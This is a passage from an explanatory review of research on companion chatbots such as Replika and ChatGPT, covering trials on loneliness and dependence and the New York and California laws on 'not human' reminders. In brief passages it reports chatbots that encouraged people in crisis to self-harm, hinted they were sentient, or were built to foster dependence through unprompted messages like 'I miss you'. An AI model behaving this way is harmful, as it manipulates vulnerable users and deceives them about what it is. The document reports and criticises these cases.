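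Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a measure of how people felt about their relationships and daily lives) or how they thought the activity had affected their dealings with others. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had gone by the end.

Guingrich and Graziano also measured anthropomorphism, with questions such as whether Replika could feel pain or love and whether it was conscious. People who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see it as more human, although lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their social lives. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables is explained by a third, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between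 wanting contact and reporting an effect.

On its face, this supports the 2022 study's emphasis on humanness. But the effects people reported were mostly good, and the more human they thought Replika was, the more they said it had helped their relationships. Anthropomorphism had no significant link with the separate measure of social health. Guingrich and Graziano measured anthropomorphism but did not experimentally vary it, so people who enjoyed the chatbot may have rated it higher on both humanness and benefit to their relationships.

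This result does not contradict Laestadius and colleagues, who traced both the comfort and the risk to the chatbot's imitation of a person. Role-taking also requires users to feel responsible for the chatbot. A person can believe that Replika feels love without feeling guilty for closing the app, and none of the 22 questions on anthropomorphism covered that sense of responsibility.

The trial found little sign that Replika was habit-forming. Four weeks after it ended, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 from the word-game group (62%). Only six of the Replika users were still chatting with it. This counts against the idea that a few weeks of regular use will hook most people. However, word games with a new puzzle every day are a demanding comparison, and playing them often does not mean people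 can't stop.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues report a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper's introduction describes what the 2022 study calls role-taking, but the trial measured dependence through distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

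The team randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial more dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.10, after adjusting for their earlier scores). They were also slightly lonelier and spent less time with other people.

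This fits the claim that heavy use can do harm, but it is weaker evidence than a trial that randomised the amount of use would give. Fang and colleagues set only a daily minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier or more attached may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT left people better or worse off than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, for example, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain that.

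The voices come closer to a test of humanness because the researchers assigned them. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people who used the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, the opposite of what we would expect if sounding more human encouraged dependence. However, the engaging voice also kept people talking for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If a voice increases dependence partly by holding people's attention, adjusting for time removes part of its effect. The apparent advantage also shrank among heavier users. The trial therefore does not support a simple rule that a more human chatbot creates more dependence, but it does not rule out a risk for heavy users.

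### Volunteers and forum posters

Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no overall harm from Replika, while the posts in the 2022 study describe people in despair. Both can be accurate, because the trial estimated the average effect on its participants, and the 2022 team searched for people who were struggling. If one user in fifty came to serious harm, the 78 people who completed the Replika half of the trial would include only one or two such users, who would barely change the average. On a forum with tens of thousands of members, the same proportion could produce hundreds of posts.

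The volunteers started using Replika because researchers paid them to, and they had to use it for at least three and a half hours in total. Many of the forum posters, by contrast, had gone to it for comfort when they had nobody else, and then saw a company change it. Nobody in either trial lost a companion they had relied on, so the trials could not reproduce the circumstances in which the 2022 study found some of its worst distress.

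Vulnerability alone may not account for the difference. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 people in the Replika group who had the most signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health conditions, with the other 47, and found no significant difference in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. A trial this small could easily have missed a difference, and it covered relationships, not crises. Still, if being lonely or unwell were enough to make Replika harmful within three weeks, the trial would probably have shown some sign of it. But the people in the 2022 posts had come to rely on the chatbot before it failed them, and three weeks of paid conversation may be too short for that reliance to develop.

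## Its use in AI ethics and in policy on companion chatbots

The 2022 study described distress among Replika users. Laestadius and colleagues asked whether a company should leave users unsure if its chatbot is sentient, whether it should profit from their dependence, and whether it owes them continued access to a companion. Ethicists who cite the study have proposed some answers. Lawmakers in New York and California have instead required repeated notices during use that the chatbot is not a person. Laestadius has criticized this requirement.

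### What a developer owes its users

Pasandi and Pasandi draw on the study most. Philosophers often decide whether something deserves moral consideration by asking whether it is conscious or can suffer, but nobody can check this for a chatbot. Pasandi and Pasandi propose looking at the relationship between the chatbot and its user instead. They sort AI systems into four tiers. For the lowest tier, such as calculators and search engines, ordinary product safety rules are enough. If a system learns a user's preferences, its maker must also explain how it adapts. Designers of chatbots that remember past conversations and mirror emotions must answer for the emotional effects. The top tier is for companions such as Replika, which companies design to produce deep and lasting bonds.

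They use the 2022 findings on dependence and role-taking to help show that Replika belongs in the top tier. They argue that a "relational impact assessment", modelled on the environmental assessments that precede large building projects, would have revealed the danger before launch. The assessment would have required Luka to tell users that it had designed Replika to produce attachment, support them before any change to a companion's personality, accept limits on making such changes without consent, and monitor vulnerable users for signs of dependence.

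The 2022 study supports some of these requirements better than others. The posts it analyzed about updates and the paywall give good reason to prepare users for changes, as does the later evidence on the removal of erotic role-play. Requiring consent is more difficult because Replika sometimes encouraged people in crisis to hurt themselves, and a company that discovers such a fault should correct it at once, even if some users like their companion as it is. Any consent rule would therefore need an exception for urgent safety fixes. Disclosure might achieve little, because many posters already knew that Replika was a commercial product and became attached to it anyway.

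Pasandi and Pasandi also want "precautionary moral consideration" for chatbots in the top tier. They reason that wrongly granting moral standing to a chatbot risks "only unnecessary caution", though they don't claim that any current AI is conscious. The Replika posts suggest another risk, that official recognition of a chatbot's interests could deepen the guilt some users already felt about deleting it. Laestadius and colleagues treated role-taking as part of the harm to users and did not argue that anyone owed the chatbot anything.

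The ethical worry about profit is that a company can gain when its chatbot seems to need the user. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes features that unlock with frequent use and programming that makes a chatbot appear to depend on daily visits, and warns that users may feel obliged to tend to it constantly. It also reports a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The survey independently supports the worry, but it shows only a correlation, and its participants came from social media communities for companion chatbots.

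In January 2025, three advocacy groups took similar complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, asking it to investigate Luka for deceptive marketing and design. They alleged that Luka promised vulnerable people therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). Pasandi and Pasandi cite the complaint as part of the Replika case but wrongly date it to late 2023.

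Washington State has gone further in regulating requests for money. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, its law restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors, including requests for spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Some Replika users felt something close to this at the paywall in 2020, but the law would not have protected the adults among them.

### What New York and California require

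In New York, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the operator must give this notice in speech or writing at the beginning of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It covers users of every age. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

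California's governor approved a narrower law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out its terms. In general, operators must tell users that a chatbot is AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. By default, it must also remind the minor to take a break, and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", at least every three hours of continued use.

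An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), would have required reminders every three hours for all users. In September 2025, legislators limited the reminders to users known to be minors. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the bill lost some support over this and other amendments. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its backing, complaining in part that the changes "sharply dial back notifications for users".

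Supporters argued that reminders could help even users who know a chatbot is not a person. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the New York Assembly member Alex Bores accepts that people know they are talking to AI, but argues that they start treating it like a human anyway and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. When trade groups objected that California already had a law against deceptive bots, staff of the state Assembly's privacy committee replied similarly that the bill also concerned "the emotional entanglement that can lead to real-world harm."

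In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Kokal (2026) tells Laestadius that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has issued a health advisory encouraging developers to include such reminders.

### The argument against reminders

The 2022 study does not appear to have shaped these rules directly. Legislative staff did not cite it in their July and September 2025 analyses of SB 243, or in the January 2026 analysis of SB 300, a bill to strengthen that law. They relied heavily on news reports and lawsuits, and took their description of Replika's paid relationship types from a *Scientific American* article. The study's clearest route into policy is through Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who set out their objections in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026.

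Their argument begins with the claim that most users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Laestadius told Kokal that people in the Replika study had formed long friendships and romances "fully aware of its status". Many of the posts support this, but the team could not check anyone's age, so the study is weak evidence about minors, the only group for whom California requires repeated reminders. There are also exceptions among adults. The September analysis of SB 243 cites a press report about a Belgian man who came to believe that a chatbot called Eliza was a real person and later died by suicide.

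Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that knowing a chatbot isn't human does not prevent strong attachment, again drawing on the Replika study along with several others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes work by Fraser and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion, so the idea has reached legislators through other research.

Fraser and colleagues write, however, that users are often fully aware "in reflective moments". Bores's argument could still hold, because a person can know something on reflection and lose sight of it during a conversation. The Replika posts show that people can become attached despite knowing, but the study did not compare users who received reminders with users who did not, so it cannot show how much attachment a timely reminder would prevent.

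Laestadius also told Kokal that someone can know a chatbot isn't human but "still maybe feel like it's still a bit sentient", a distinction the two laws miss. Role-taking depends on that feeling. People can feel guilty about neglecting a pet without thinking it is human, and users who read a notice that Replika isn't human can likewise still wonder whether it gets lonely.

In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says New York's notice must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but Section 1702 contains no such requirement. A notice with those words would challenge the belief behind role-taking much more directly, and it might also hurt users more.

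In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo explains that people tell chatbots personal things because they expect no judgement, teasing or gossip, and that confiding makes them feel closer. Reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot could therefore strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken. It could also lead them to reveal more to companies that, as she tells Higley, do not have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

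The Replika study only partly supports the idea that reminding users a chatbot is artificial may lead them to confide more. It describes posters who valued a listener that did not judge them. Similarly, users quoted in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* liked having somewhere to talk without being judged or burdening friends, and *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that human-like characteristics in counselling chatbots sometimes reduce what people disclose. But these findings concern what people think of a chatbot or how it is designed, and do not show that users who already know it is artificial will confide more after a reminder.

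The most serious objection to reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is that the reminders could distress people who have nobody else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which a chatbot comforts users but they are sad that it isn't human. Laestadius connects this with the Replika study, where some users felt suicidal after the chatbot behaved in ways that broke the illusion. The comparison is loose, because those users had received erratic or hurtful replies from the companion itself, sometimes during a crisis, and a short notice from the operator may feel different.

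Campos-Castillo also fears that a reminder could lead someone to attempt suicide to join the chatbot in its reality. She cites a young person whose final message expressed that wish, and two teenagers who had written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. She acknowledges that it is unclear whether an interest in alternate realities led to risky chatbot use or both came from other troubles. The September analysis of SB 243 describes two deaths in which the chatbot had reportedly encouraged the user to join it. These cases do not show that a reminder caused the wish, and they provide stronger support for stopping chatbots from encouraging it.

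### Weighing the risk

The argument that reminders cause harm is in tension with its premise that users already know a chatbot is artificial. If they know, a reminder adds no information and should do little harm or good. To make users sad or lead them to confide more, it would have to bring the fact to mind at a particular moment, which might also loosen their attachment, as Bores hopes. The evidence therefore supports uncertainty about reminders more than a prediction of harm.

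Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some settings, and they call for research on how to word them and when to send them. They expect the risk to be higher when a user has come to the chatbot out of loneliness than during a less emotional conversation. New York's three-hour limit, however, applies whatever the user is talking about.

The timing also affects who sees the notices. The September analysis of SB 243 puts average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day, so a typical user in New York would rarely see more than the opening notice. Later notices would mostly reach people in very long sessions. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot became more dependent on it. Repeated reminders may therefore best reach the users lawmakers most want to help, who may also be the most easily hurt.

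Others think reminders are too weak. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, a submission on a Washington bill, The Nexus of Privacy objects that a notice every three hours cannot counter a chatbot that constantly refers to itself as "I". Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, argued in a February 2025 report, quoted in the SB 1119 analysis, that chatbots' design gives a misleading sense of "humanness" despite reminders within the product. Neither criticism comes with measurements of the reminders' effects, so, like the 2026 paper, they don't settle the matter.

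Laestadius told Kokal that direct evidence is hard to get because the people of most interest are in emotional crisis, which researchers cannot easily reproduce in a laboratory and which makes ethical approval difficult. She wants chatbot companies, which hold the relevant data, to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. It would be safer to start by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders among users who are not in crisis. Researchers might also be able to compare New York, whose law requires repeated reminders for adults, with California, whose law does not, but only if companies send different notices in the two states.

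### Honesty without repeated reminders

Laestadius's opposition to repeated reminders is consistent with the concern about honesty in the 2022 study. She told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie to a user about its status, and that the law should prohibit marketing that makes its status ambiguous. Replika's hints that it might be sentient and Luka's advertising that the chatbot cared about users did not meet that standard. A company can correct both without interrupting a conversation, by making sure the chatbot answers truthfully when asked and removing the claim from its advertising.

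California's SB 1119, as amended in June 2026, would apply part of this approach to children. Operators would have to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious or human, discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. The bill also keeps usage reminders, but the other rules address the causes of role-taking more directly because they cover what the chatbot claims to be and what it appears to want.

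The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have partly done this for adults too. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use, and committee staff cited unprompted messages such as "I miss you" as an example of what the rule should prevent. The law California passed contains no such rule.
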